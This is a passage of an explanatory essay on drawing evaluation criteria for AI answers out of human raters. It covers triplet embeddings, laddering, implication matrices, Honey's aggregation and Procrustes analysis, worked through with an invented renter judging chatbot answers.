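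The rankings agree more on some of these than on others. Width came first in all of them. Naturalness made the wordless top eleven with a single mention, the same number as a category that was left out. Bass came fourth in the wordless ranking but much lower in the other two. Sharpness was sixth among the grid constructs but never appeared in the wordless results. Choisel and Wickelmaier say that 11 successful listeners are too few for a conclusive comparison.

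The eight attributes helped explain which sounds listeners preferred. In a follow-up experiment included in Wickelmaier's thesis, listeners compared the sounds on each attribute, and the researchers condensed the results into two scores. These scores accounted for 94% of the variation in preference for the classical recordings and 84% for the pop recordings. The analysis was exploratory and used few sounds, so the percentages would probably be lower for new recordings.

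### Odd-one-out choices and embeddings

In the second wordless method, which requires less of each person, someone sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. A computer then fits an embedding, which is a list of numbers for each item, to thousands or millions of these choices. *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) used this method with photographs of 1,854 kinds of objects.

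In their model, each number records how much of some quality an object has. It can be zero but never negative. The similarity S of two objects is the sum, over all the qualities, of one object's number times the other's. The probability that a person groups i with j, leaving k as the odd one out, is

P(i with j) = exp(S(i,j)) / [exp(S(i,j)) + exp(S(i,k)) + exp(S(j,k))]

Zheng and colleagues observe that a tomato might go with a lipstick because both are red, or with a rock because people can throw both. In an invented example of how the model handles this, the tomato scores 1.5 for redness and 1 for throwability, the lipstick 1 and 0, and the rock 0 and 1. The similarity is then 1.5 for tomato and lipstick, 1 for tomato and rock, and 0 for lipstick and rock. The formula makes the rock the odd one out 55% of the time, the lipstick 33% and the tomato 12%.

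The computer starts with random numbers and adjusts them to make people's choices as probable as possible, while a penalty pushes every number toward zero unless it helps predict those choices. A recovered dimension is one column of the resulting table, with a number for each object. The computer isn't told about qualities such as redness, so researchers interpret each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest numbers. If these are a tomato, a fire truck and a lipstick, the dimension is probably redness. Unlike a construct, a dimension has only one named end, and a zero means that the quality is absent.

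Zheng and colleagues fitted the model to 1,450,119 choices, about 0.13% of all possible triads, and recovered 49 dimensions. The model predicted 63.7% of choices on new triads, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Because people disagree, even a perfect model could have reached only about 67.3%. When the researchers refitted the model from other random starting points, about 39 of the dimensions closely matched from run to run, so the other ten or so are less certain.

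Hebart and colleagues described the project more fully in 2020. *How the mind sees the world* (2020), a commentary by Riesenhuber, explains that people found most of the 49 dimensions easy to name and largely agreed on the names. Six to eleven dimensions per object were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's accuracy. In another test, participants rated objects on an unnamed dimension after seeing only pictures that were high or low on it. Their ratings still helped predict which objects people would judge similar. So researchers can use examples to teach new raters a dimension, even if nobody has a good word for it.

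The same task works on language models, since they can also pick an odd one out. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected about 4.7 million choices each from GPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which saw the photographs. They compared these with 4.7 million human choices. For each of the three, they fitted an embedding and tested it on other choices from the same source:

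| Who chose | Correct predictions | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% |

These figures show that all three chose in an orderly way, though not necessarily the same way. Of 66 dimensions, 38 had at least a loose counterpart in all three embeddings. People had dimensions for red, white and black that the models lacked, and the models had narrower categories, such as vegetables and headwear. Both models are now several generations old, so current ones may well judge color more as people do. Still, a developer who replaced raters' choices with a model's would have to check for missing dimensions like these. Another reason for caution, cited in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), is that the structure in language models' judgments has varied with the task.

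### Reading three answers at a time

The studies above used sounds, pictures and descriptions of objects. AI answers can run to several hundred words, and no published study seems to have tested either method on them. The most obvious obstacle is time. In *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations*, each participant judged 330 triads of pictures and set aside between half an hour and an hour. Reading three 300-word answers takes nearly four minutes at 240 words a minute, so 330 triads of new answers would take more than 20 hours.

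Perceptual structure analysis reuses the same few answers, so raters soon wouldn't have to read every word. A researcher could also show each triad once and ask all three questions about it. Seven answers would then need 35 screens, which would take a little over two hours if raters reread every answer in full. But a rater who sees the three questions together may make the replies fit one another, which would weaken the test of consistency.

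Embeddings need more judgments, but not always millions. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used 30 words and 3,600 judgments about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. An embedding with three dimensions predicted 75% of the judgments held back for testing, which matched the average agreement between people. The researchers estimated that 3,600 was about ten times the minimum. If the same held for 30 answers to one prompt, roughly 360 judgments might be enough, which would take about 23 hours of reading, split among a group of raters. Three dimensions may be too few for AI answers, though, and it would be much safer to start with short answers.

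Many qualities that matter in AI answers come in degrees, which makes them hard to judge with yes-or-no questions. Choisel and Wickelmaier had this problem with the width of recordings. Their set included a mono recording, which made the others easy to call wide. Without it, the word would have been much harder to apply, even though the other recordings might still have differed in width.

Suppose four answers contain zero, one, four and ten caveats. A rater may say that the answers with four and ten share nothing that the answer with one lacks, since all three express doubt. But one caveat seems like none next to ten, so she may also say that the answers with one and ten share nothing that the answer with zero lacks. By transitivity, the answer with zero must then have whatever the answers with four and ten share. She will deny this, and the test will count a contradiction. She can perceive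 doubt, but her cutoff for counting it depends on which answers she is comparing. Embeddings handle this better because their numbers can take any value.

One weakness of triplet comparisons is that researchers usually pool everyone's choices. Zheng and colleagues' formula treats disagreement between people like one person's inconsistency. If half the raters sort answers by tone and the other half by accuracy, the embedding may show both dimensions, as if everyone used both. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to know what a minority of raters care about. Perceptual structure analysis keeps each person's features separate.

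As in the interview, differences in topic can obscure all other differences unless all the answers respond to one prompt. Another option is to narrow the question, as *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* did by asking people which two objects were most similar in appearance, in concept or in the setting where they would find them. Raters could judge which two answers are most alike "as advice you would act on". Narrower wording, such as "in how certain they sound", would reintroduce the designer's criterion. Researchers can also fit models to records of which answer people preferred, but those choices reflect both how the answers differ and how much people like them.

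For most developers, the wordless methods are probably more useful as a check on an interview than as a replacement for one. After the renter has named her constructs, the interviewer can ask the 12 questions about four answers she has already read. If {A, E} doesn't appear among her features, she may not reliably notice when an answer "admits what it does not know," even though she named that construct. If an unexpected group appears, the interviewer can show her those answers and ask what they have in common.

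## Laddering from a named difference to the reason it matters

Even if the renter passes that check and reliably notices when an answer "admits what it does not know", a developer couldn't do much with her construct. The developer can't tell from it why she wants the admission, and two graders could easily disagree about which sentences count as one. Laddering deals with both problems by asking "why does that matter?" to move up to her reasons and "how can you tell?" to move down to the signs she goes by.

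Dennis Hinkle, a doctoral student of Kelly's, devised the upward questions for his 1965 thesis. The story goes that Hinkle told Kelly he had never made clear exactly what a construct was, and Kelly suggested that Hinkle work it out. Hinkle concluded that a construct's meaning lies in what it implies and what implies it.

*Hinkle's theory of construct implications*, in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, describes how Hinkle tested this. He collected ten constructs from each person by having them compare themselves with two people they knew. He asked which pole of each construct they would rather be described by, and kept asking why until he had ten more constructs from their reasons. Then he asked, for each pair of constructs, whether changing on one would probably mean changing on the other. Later research upheld his prediction that the reasons have more of these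 implications than the constructs people start from.

Bannister and Mair coined the term "laddering" in 1968 and also wrote about laddering downward, which Landfield later called pyramiding. *Laddering*, in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, gives this history and an example of what the upward questions can reveal. When Stojnov and colleagues laddered "war" against "peace" with Serbs, in a study published in 1997, they reached "surviving" against "being slaughtered". Someone who had recorded only the preference for war would have misunderstood the reason for it.

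### One construct in both directions

In the invented landlord interview, the interviewer asks the renter which pole she prefers, and she picks "admits what it does not know". She says it matters because then she knows what to check. Checking matters to her because she once missed a deadline after relying on a wrong date from a website. She cares about deadlines because she doesn't want to be at her landlord's mercy again. The interviewer asks for an opposite at each step.

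Then they move down the ladder to concrete details. She can tell that answer A admits something because it says the deadline depends on where she lives. The interviewer asks whether a line at the bottom saying "AI can make mistakes" would count too. She says it wouldn't, because it doesn't tell her what to check.

| Step | Preferred pole | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Up 3 | I can stand up to my landlord | I'm at my landlord's mercy |
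| Up 2 | I meet the deadline | I lose my claim over a date |
| Up 1 | I know what to check | I have to trust all of it or none of it |
| Start | Admits what it does not know | Sounds certain throughout |
| Down 1 | Names the fact that is in doubt | Only warns of possible mistakes |
| Down 2 | Says the deadline varies by place | Gives 30 days as if it applied everywhere |

The downward answers are signs that a grader can check. The upward answers show what the criterion is for, and that purpose affects which signs count. A grader who had only the original construct might have passed an answer for its stock warning. The purpose also shows that an answer could help her without expressing doubt, if it gave the correct deadline for each place.

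Asking which pole someone prefers can mislead, though, because their ideal can lie anywhere between the two, as Kilwinger and van Dam (2021) point out in *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*. The renter may like one caveat but hate ten, since ten would leave her checking everything. So the interviewer should ask how much is enough. If a rater dislikes both poles, the interviewer can continue with the psychologist Robert Neimeyer's "dialectical laddering".

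### From one person's ladder to a map of the group

Market researchers took up laddering to find out why people buy things. In 1982 Jonathan Gutman set out means-end theory, which holds that people choose products for attributes that lead to consequences they want, and want those consequences because of their personal values. The standard guide is Reynolds and Gutman's *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (1988). Laddering can uncover reasons that few questionnaire designers would have thought of. For example, one woman in a study of snacks preferred flavored chips because they taste strong. The strong taste made her eat less, so she wouldn't get fat and would have a better figure, which mattered for her self-esteem.

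Laddering fails from some starting points. When the researchers asked people to compare fast-food restaurants, they got differences such as hamburgers versus chicken, which they couldn't connect to anything personal. Giving people an occasion helped, such as stopping for lunch with the children on the way home from shopping. The phrase "as advice you would act on" should help in the same way when people compare AI answers.

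To combine many ladders, the researcher first codes them by classifying each reply as an attribute, consequence or value and giving one label to replies that mean the same thing. Hardly any two people will share a label that is too narrow, while labels that are too broad make the map uninformative. Kilwinger and van Dam, who interviewed 31 banana farmers in Uganda about where to get planting material, saw a particular danger in merging opposites. Merging "improved cultivar" and "traditional cultivar" into "cultivar type" showed that the type mattered for disease resistance, but hid the farmers' disagreement about which type was better. Merging "admits doubt" and "sounds certain" into "handles uncertainty" would similarly hide the disagreement a developer most needs to see.

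Next, the researcher counts how often each label leads to each other label. Suppose twelve other renters give one ladder each:

- Four say that admitting what it doesn't know tells them what to check, which gives them peace of mind.
- Three say that sending them back to the lease tells them what to check, so they meet the deadline.
- Three say that being told what to do first helps them meet the deadline, so they can stand up to the landlord.
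- Two say that being told what to do first gives them peace of mind.

The table of counts is called an implication matrix. Plain numbers here count direct links, and numbers in parentheses count indirect links, which have another step in between.

| From | Know what to check | Meet the deadline | Peace of mind | Stand up to the landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits what it does not know | 4 | 0 | (4) | 0 |
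| Sends me back to the lease | 3 | (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Says what to do first | 0 | 3 | 2 | (3) |
| Know what to check | – | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Meet the deadline | 0 | – | 0 | 3 |

The researcher then picks a cutoff, the minimum count a link needs to appear on the hierarchical value map, a diagram with attributes at the bottom, values at the top and lines for the links that meet the cutoff. If the researcher counts only direct links, a cutoff of 2 keeps all seven. A cutoff of 3 drops only the link from "says what to do first" to peace of mind. A cutoff of 4 leaves a single chain, from admitting doubt to knowing what to check to peace of mind.

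The map no longer shows deadlines, although six of the twelve renters mentioned them, because those six reached deadlines by two different routes and fewer than four people took each one. A developer who saw only this map might conclude that renters want reassurance, and so reward soothing language.

Reynolds and Gutman recommend trying several cutoffs, usually between 3 and 5 for 50 to 60 people. They say that a cutoff of 4 with 50 people can typically account for as many as two-thirds of the links. Kilwinger and van Dam kept far fewer. Their farmers produced 420 different direct links, and this is how many survived:

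| Cutoff | Counting every mention | Counting each farmer once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 420 |
| 2 | 222 | 168 |
| 3 | 144 | 90 |
| 4 | 109 | 51 |
| 6 | 53 | 24 |

The two columns differ because several of a person's ladders often lead to the same reason, so a count of mentions includes everything above that point more than once. The choice of count affects which items appear on the map as well as how many. Kilwinger and van Dam compared two maps of about the same size (53 and 51 links). The map based on mentions included 15 of the farmers' 25 values, while the one based on people included only 6. They suggest counting mentions to study why people value something, and counting people to study how they evaluate it. For criteria that will apply to everyone, counting people seems safer even for studying reasons, because counting mentions can let one talkative rater put a private concern on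 the map.

A missing link is also hard to interpret. If one group of farmers connects low pesticide use with health and another doesn't, the second group may care less about health, may not know about the risk, or may farm organically and never think about pesticides. Raters could likewise have different reasons for not mentioning privacy when they judge a chatbot.

### Interviews and questionnaires

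Soft laddering is done as a free conversation. In hard laddering, people fill in a questionnaire, for example by writing an attribute in one box and the reason it matters in the next. Ter Hofstede and colleagues (1998), in *An Investigation into the Association Pattern Technique*, studied a more restrictive version in which respondents tick links in two ready-made tables, one from attributes to consequences and one from consequences to values.

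The *User guide to means end chain analysis* from CGIAR, an agricultural research network, puts a soft laddering study at about 40 interviews. Questionnaires can reach many more people, but according to the guide they capture fewer of the respondents' own categories. That is a serious drawback when the goal is to find criteria the designers didn't think of.

The two approaches may not agree. In *Online measurement of mental representation of complex spatial decision problems*, members of a Dutch household panel explained their choices in two travel tasks. One method started with open questions, and the other, hard laddering, showed people the possible attributes and benefits. As the researchers expected, showing the options made a difference. Kerry's checklist had a similar effect on teachers.

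McDonald, Thyne and McMorland (2008) add that soft and hard laddering have different conventions for deciding when a ladder has reached a value, so two maps could differ at the top even if the respondents hold the same values.

Phillips and Reynolds (2009), in *A hard look at hard laddering*, reviewed studies of whether people's answers move from attributes to values. The studies had reached conflicting conclusions, which Phillips and Reynolds blame on violations of the method's assumptions. They may be right, but Reynolds helped develop the method, and they made their case partly by reclassifying the codes. If reclassifying the codes can change the conclusion, the hierarchy depends a good deal on who does the coding.

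For AI outputs, it probably makes sense to interview a few dozen raters first, then build a questionnaire from what they say. The questionnaire can show how common each reason is. It should leave a blank space for reasons that nobody gave in the interviews.

### Reasons made up on the spot

A more basic worry is that people who can't explain a preference will invent an explanation if someone keeps asking. Reynolds and Gutman reproduce an interview in which this may well have happened. The respondent liked the carbonation in wine coolers but saw no benefit in it and had "no particular reason" for liking it. The interviewer waited silently. The respondent then said that carbonation was crisp and refreshing, and soon described the drink as a reward for finishing a chore. Reynolds and Gutman present the silence as good technique, but people will say things just to end an awkward silence.

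The best reply comes from *Snakes versus ladders* (Neimeyer, Anderson and Stockton, 2001), which used laddering with 103 university students. Students who started from something more concrete needed more steps to reach their core themes, as one would expect if laddering follows a real structure. Students also took longer to give the higher reasons, found them harder to put into words and rated them as more important.

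Only some of this evidence helps. People would also be slow and struggle for words if they were making something up, and "purpose in life" will sound more important than "good at parties" no matter who says it. The number of steps is better evidence, but it shows that people's ideas have an order. The reasons could still have played no part in any choice. Reynolds and Gutman themselves report that people are poor at recognizing which of their own distinctions best separates the brands.

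The reasons in a ladder don't always run in one direction. Some of the Ugandan farmers wanted to expand the farm to earn more money, and others wanted money so that they could expand. Kilwinger and van Dam think this is normal for producers, who reinvest their profits. A rater could similarly want short answers because they are clear and clear answers because they are short. An interviewer should record these reasons as a circle, because forcing them into a ladder would create a hierarchy that the rater doesn't have.

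With AI outputs, the interviewer can easily test a suspicious reason by showing the renter two new answers that both express doubt, only one of which says what to check. If she doesn't care which one she gets, her reason was probably improvised.

### When the answers run out

Other people simply have no more to say. By Reynolds and Gutman's account, about three-quarters of respondents manage two or three ladders in an interview that typically lasts 60 to 75 minutes. The rest can't get beyond one. The guide has several remedies:

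- Ask about a particular occasion when the person used the product.
- Ask what would happen without it.
- Ask why the person doesn't choose the alternative.
- Ask how their habits have changed over the years.
- Ask why other people might want it.

One respondent bought 12-ounce bottles "out of habit" and could give no other reason. The interviewer asked why not 16 ounces and learned that the larger bottle got warm, that the respondent threw the rest away, and that wasting money felt like failing in their responsibility for the family budget. An interviewer could likewise ask the renter what she would do if an answer gave no hint of doubt.

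Sometimes people have an answer but would rather not give it. *Laddering*, a glossary entry from the Association for Qualitative Research, warns that the technique can be very intrusive and stressful. Reynolds and Gutman suggest returning to a sensitive point later or talking about it in the third person. They also mention that interviewers can reveal something personal about themselves, "typically fabricated", but call this the most dangerous option. An interviewer who wants honest answers shouldn't use it.

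Laddering can usually stop earlier. *Advanced*, a page about a laddering program, explains that the program stops after two levels because software can't notice a person's discomfort as a human interviewer can. Two levels may often be enough for judging AI answers. A reason like "I know what to check" helps a developer tell a useful caveat from a useless one. "Peace of mind" is at the top of so many ladders that it hardly distinguishes one answer from another.

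### Chains that belong to nobody

With a cutoff of 3, the twelve renters' map contains a path from admitting doubt to knowing what to check, then to meeting the deadline and standing up to the landlord. None of the twelve described this whole path, though it is believable and matches the first renter's ladder. Those who linked doubt to checking went on to peace of mind, while those who linked checking to the deadline had started from the lease.

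Hostettler (2024), in *Using vs. Purchasing Industrial Robots*, interviewed 14 men at two Swiss metal-cutting companies, six who decided on purchases and eight who operated the machines. He showed them pictures of a human, an industrial robot and a collaborative robot loading parts into a machine, asked how the three were alike or different, and laddered the answers. He drew a separate map for each group, tried cutoffs of 2, 3 and 4, and chose 3, which kept 40.51% of the links.

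Hostettler acknowledges that a chain can appear even if no single respondent gave all of it. With six deciders and a cutoff of 3, three people could supply the lower link of a chain and the other three the upper link.

Reynolds and Gutman accept that this can happen, because their map is meant to summarize links across a group. They partly guard against it by checking the indirect links. In their made-up data on wine coolers, the map has a path from "crisp" to self-esteem, but no ladder contains both. For the twelve renters, the indirect counts between "admits what it does not know" and the two later steps are zero, which shows that nobody gave the full chain. But even when every pair of steps appears together in some ladder, it's possible that nobody gave the full sequence, so a developer should check the original ladders before turning a chain into a criterion.

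The separate maps in Hostettler's study were still useful. Operators and deciders both valued robots that could run unattended, but operators connected this with less heavy, repetitive work and a more meaningful job, while deciders connected it with output, costs and a sound investment. Pooling the two groups could have produced a chain from meaningful work to a good return that neither group had in mind. Experts and ordinary users may also agree that an AI answer should cite its sources but want the citations for different reasons, so it makes sense to map them separately too.

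### A planned study of AI-generated code

In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) plan to use laddering in interviews with people who judge AI outputs at work. The paper is a registered report, which sets out a study's methods before the results are in. When it was published in July 2026, they had collected 163 survey responses from software professionals in Finland, between December 2025 and February 2026, but had not yet done the interviews, so it has no laddering results.

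They plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals for about 40 minutes each, combining laddering with more open interviews. Participants will rank scenarios of what generative AI can do, from simple code generation to more autonomous work, and relate the most relevant one to their own experience. The interviewer will ask questions such as "What would you evaluate in this?" and keep asking why. Afterward, participants will rank their chains by relevance and can correct them, which should catch some of the interviewer's mistakes.

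In the plan's example, someone avoids using AI to review AI-generated code because it would reduce their awareness of the code, which they see as a matter of professional integrity. That ladder starts from a way of checking code, whereas the renter's started from a difference between answers. The study could therefore explain why programmers review code as they do without showing what they think makes code good or bad. Showing them three solutions to the same problem and laddering from the differences they name would elicit those criteria more directly.

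## Rating outputs on the named dimensions and merging many people's grids

Laddering gives a researcher the reasons behind a rater's constructs, but one rater may still list the same distinction twice in different words, and two raters may use the same phrase to mean different things. Comparing the ratings in their repertory grids helps the researcher detect both problems.

### One renter's grid

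Suppose the renter reads six new answers, this time to a question about a broken heater. The interviewer again labels them A to F. The renter rates each answer from 1 to 5 on her three constructs, where 5 means that the first pole fits completely.

| Construct | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says what to do first / lists everything | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Talks to me as an adult / talks down to me | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
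| Admits what it does not know / sounds certain throughout | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The first two rows are almost the same. The correlation, r, measures how closely two rows move together, from −1 to 1. To calculate it, the researcher subtracts each row's mean, which is 3 in all three cases. The first row becomes 2, 1, −1, −2, 1, −1 and the second becomes 2, 1, −2, −1, 1, −1. Multiplying them answer by answer and adding up gives 11. The squares in each row add up to 12, so

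r = 11 / √(12 × 12) = 0.92

The same arithmetic gives −0.46 for the first and third rows and −0.64 for the second and third.

The researcher then turns each correlation into a distance, 1 − |r|, which gives 0.08, 0.54 and 0.36. The formula ignores the sign of r because it depends on which pole the interviewer happened to write on the left. If the interviewer had written "sounds certain throughout" on the left, −0.64 would have been 0.64.

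Clustering joins the two closest constructs, then the next closest, and stops when every remaining distance is above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.3, the first two constructs merge and the third, "admits what it does not know", stays separate. With a cutoff of 0.4, the third construct joins them if the researcher uses its distance to the nearest member of the cluster (0.36), but not if the researcher averages its distances to both members (0.45).

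A developer probably shouldn't treat "says what to do first" and "talks to me as an adult" as one criterion, despite their correlation of 0.92. In the deposit interview, the renter grouped two answers because both said what to do first, and then called one of them patronizing. She can tell the two qualities apart, but none of the six heater answers gave her much reason to. Suppose the interviewer adds a seventh answer that starts with a clear first step but also explains what a heater is, and she rates it 5 on the first construct and 1 on the second. The correlation falls to 0.49 and the distance rises to 0.51, well above the cutoff.

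A single answer that the rater scores differently on two merged constructs can therefore separate them again. Chatbots that get to the point may also tend to be respectful, so her ratings could match even if she means different things by the two constructs. When constructs cluster, it makes sense to go back to the rater with an answer that should score high on one and low on the other.

Principal component analysis is the other common way to simplify a grid. It finds the weighted sum of constructs that accounts for as much of the variation in the ratings as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. In the renter's grid, once the three rows are on the same scale, the first component accounts for 79% of the variation. Its correlations with the three constructs are 0.91, 0.97 and −0.76, so answers that score high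 on it are direct, respectful and certain.

This would be bad to reward because the renter wants to be told when an answer is uncertain, and a model trained toward the high end would learn to leave that out. The evidence that expressing uncertainty goes with condescension is also weak. With only six answers, two unrelated constructs would show a correlation as strong as −0.64 about one time in six.

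### Poles that are not opposites

All of this arithmetic assumes that a construct is a single line with a pole at each end, but an answer could fit both poles or neither. The renter might give a 3 to an answer that tells her to call her landlord first and then lists ten other options, and also to one that neither sets priorities nor lists much.

In *The quantitative side of the Repertory Grid Technique*, Karapanos and Martens divide constructs into three types. In a negation, such as "practical" against "impractical", one pole just denies the other. In an opposition, such as "professional" against "amateurish", the second pole has its own word. The poles of the remaining constructs, such as "easy" against "powerful", aren't opposites at all. The researchers compared an earlier grid study of their own with one by Hassenzahl and Wessler:

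| Type of construct | Karapanos and Martens | Hassenzahl and Wessler |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 67% | 35% |
| Opposition | 17% | 26% |
| Neither | 16% | 39% |

They suggest two reasons for the difference. Their participants looked at sketched scenarios of early product ideas and were asked to evaluate them, while the other study used working prototypes and aimed to inform design. Raters who read real AI answers may be closer to the second group, in which case a developer should expect quite a few constructs like "easy" versus "powerful".

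Ordinary opposites may not form a single scale either. Karapanos and Martens had 14 people rate three product concepts on four pairs of words, two negations and two oppositions. If two poles are the ends of one line, the ratings for one should mirror the ratings for the other. For all four pairs, a two-dimensional model fitted better than a one-dimensional model.

Even so, a single dimension accounted for 75% of the variation for "creative" and 86% to 90% for the other three, so one scale kept most of what people meant. The test was small and showed no clear difference between negations and oppositions. For AI outputs, it seems enough to use one scale where the poles are plain opposites and to ask for two separate ratings where the rater hesitates. The renter could rate how well an answer sets priorities and, separately, how much it lists.

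Karapanos and Martens also found that by the time people rate, they often can't remember what they meant when they named a construct. They recommend letting participants review the list before rating, to remove duplicates and reword whatever no longer makes sense.

They would also rather have people compare items directly than score them one at a time. They cite an experiment by de Ridder in which people judged the same images within a larger set that was mostly good or mostly poor. The rest of the set affected people's scores but had a negligible effect on their comparisons. A rater's 4 for "admits what it does not know" could similarly depend on how evasive the other answers are. Asking which of two answers admits more would help, but six answers would require 15 comparisons per construct.

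### The same word and different words

Suppose the three rows in the renter's grid came from three different people. The first and third call their constructs "clear", and the second calls hers "direct". A researcher who groups constructs by name will put the first and third together, although their ratings correlate at −0.46. One may mean clear about what to do, and the other clear about what the AI doesn't know. The first and second people used different words but rated the answers almost identically.

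Averaging the two "clear" rows makes the problem worse. Answer A got 5 from one renter and 2 from the other, and answer C got 2 and 5, so both average 3.5. Answer B got 4 from each, which gives it the highest average of the six, although neither renter thought it was the clearest. Karapanos and Martens warn against both sorting constructs by their wording without checking the ratings and averaging across people who may see the items differently.

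Ratings alone can also mislead, as the heater answers showed. Merging dimensions is safest when their wording and ratings agree and the raters accept the merged wording.

Sorting by meaning is still the usual first step, and researchers normally have two people do it independently. Two coders did this in *Mapping Perceptions of Humanness in Speech-Based Intelligent Personal Assistant Interaction*, with 266 constructs that people had used to compare voice assistants and a human. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

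κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agree on 80% of constructs and chance alone would produce 20%, kappa is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The two coders in the study reached 0.76, which is high. But they agreed on 100% of constructs about the speaker's identity and role, and only 51.2% of those about "linguistic content", such as length, formality and politeness. People are likely to mention these qualities among the first things they say about a written answer, so it makes sense to check agreement for each category when sorting constructs about chatbots.

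### Honey's method

Peter Honey proposed a method in 1979 that compares constructs by their ratings within each person's grid and by their meaning between grids. Rojon, McDowall and Saunders (2019), in *A novel use of Honey's aggregation approach*, applied it to interviews with 25 managers and professionals about performance at work. Each participant chose nine people they had worked with (three high performers, three medium and three low), compared them in triads and rated them on the resulting constructs. Because everyone rated different people, the researchers couldn't correlate one participant's ratings with another's.

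Honey's method needs one extra row for an overall rating. Suppose the renter rates the heater answers 4, 5, 3, 1, 3 and 2 for how good they are as advice. For each construct, the researcher adds up the differences between these ratings and the construct's ratings. The researcher then reverses the overall ratings, so that 5 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2, and adds up the differences again, in case low ratings on the construct go with high overall ratings. The gap between the two totals is the similarity score.

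| Construct | Total difference | Total with overall ratings reversed | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what to do first | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| Talks to me as an adult | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Admits what it does not know | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the study by Rojon and colleagues, one manager's construct about whether people stop thinking about work at five o'clock had totals of 4 and 24, for a score of 20.

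The researcher next ranks each person's constructs by score and splits them into top, middle and tail thirds. The coders then pool everyone's constructs and sort them into categories by meaning. They keep the categories made up mostly of top and middle constructs and discard those with more tail constructs than top ones.

The 25 participants produced 317 constructs. One researcher sorted them into nine categories and the other into 12, and their categories matched for only 55% of the constructs. A panel of five experts sorted the rest, and the final list had 11 categories. Two of these, self-confidence and work-life balance, were missing from both established models of job performance that the researchers used for comparison. Only four participants had mentioned work-life balance, so a rule that kept only common criteria would have removed it. Honey's method can keep a rare criterion if it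 matters to the people who named it.

The renter's grid shows a weakness in the similarity score, though. "Admits what it does not know" scores 0 and goes into the tail, even though her ladder led from this construct to standing up to her landlord. Her overall ratings may explain why. She liked both answer B, which admits a lot, and answer A, which admits little, perhaps because A gave the rule for where she lives and had less to admit. The score can only detect a construct when more of it is consistently better, or consistently worse, across the outputs being rated, so a researcher should look through the tail before discarding it.

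### Laying one person's map over another's

People can all rate the same AI outputs, which allows more statistical methods for merging their grids. The simplest is to stack everyone's constructs in one long table and run a principal component analysis on it. A rater with 18 constructs then counts three times as much as a rater with six, unless the researcher corrects for it. A component can also group together people who see the outputs quite differently.

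Generalized Procrustes analysis, which the statistician John Gower introduced in 1975, keeps each person's grid in one piece. It treats a grid as a map on which every output is a point and every construct is an axis. Two people with entirely different constructs may still place the outputs in the same pattern. The computer turns each map, flips it if necessary, and stretches or shrinks it until all the maps lie on top of one another as closely as possible. The quantity it minimizes is

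Σᵢ ‖ sᵢXᵢQᵢ − G ‖²

Here Xᵢ is person i's table of ratings, with outputs as rows, constructs as columns and each column's mean subtracted. Columns of zeros fill out the tables with fewer constructs. Qᵢ is the rotation or reflection, sᵢ is the amount of stretching, and G is the average of all the adjusted tables. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared entries. The stretching has to keep the total size of the tables fixed, because otherwise shrinking them all to zero would give a perfect fit. The computer fits every table to the average, recalculates the average and repeats until the average stops changing.

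Grice and Assad (2009), in *Generalized Procrustes Analysis*, illustrate this with two invented people who rate breakfast cereals on their own terms, from −3 to 3:

| Construct | Cereal A | Cereal B | Cereal C | Ideal cereal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe: sweet | −3 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| Joe: crunchy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mary: expensive | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Mary: healthy | −2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

Joe and Mary use none of the same words, but both put cereals A and B close together and cereal C near the ideal. Rotating Joe's map a quarter turn makes it line up almost exactly with Mary's. The average map then accounts for 99% of the variation in the adjusted ratings, a figure called the consensus proportion.

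The rotation, however, lines up Joe's "sweet" with Mary's "healthy", which nobody would write into a rubric as one criterion. Joe and Mary agree about which of these four cereals are alike, but they would probably disagree about a fifth that was sugary and unhealthy. The analysis is good at finding people who sort a set of outputs in the same way, but it can't show that they do so for the same reason.

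Although Grice and Assad describe the consensus proportion as running from 0 to 1, it can't fall below 0.5 with two people, because after the best rotation the average always keeps at least half of the variation. A researcher therefore has to compare the proportion with what chance would produce. To estimate that, the computer shuffles the items in each person's grid and repeats the whole analysis several hundred times, recording the new proportion each time.

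Grice and Assad did this with 19 high school students who had spent a week together at a summer science academy. Each student named ten constructs and rated 25 people, including themselves, on each one. The consensus proportion was 0.45, and none of 500 shuffled versions of the data produced one as high. So the students shared a view of one another, but it accounted for less than half of the variation in their ratings.

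Stretching the ratings requires a judgment about why a rater avoided the ends of the scale. One student, Eric, never used them, and the analysis multiplied his ratings by 1.51 to make them comparable with the other raters'. This is reasonable if Eric is just a cautious rater, but it exaggerates the differences he saw if he really thought the other students were much alike. It would also exaggerate the differences seen by a rater who found six AI answers almost equally condescending.

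For a developer, the most useful result may be the list of people whose maps fit the average badly. They could be careless raters or a minority with a different view of the outputs, and the developer can start to find out which by looking at their constructs.

### Testing the scales on new listeners

The audio researchers Jan Berg and Francis Rumsey turned constructs from interviews into shared scales, then gave the scales to other people. In the thesis *Systematic evaluation of perceived spatial quality in surround sound systems*, Berg asked whether personal constructs could yield attributes with "sufficient common meaning" for a group. A developer needs to know the same thing before giving one rater's words to another.

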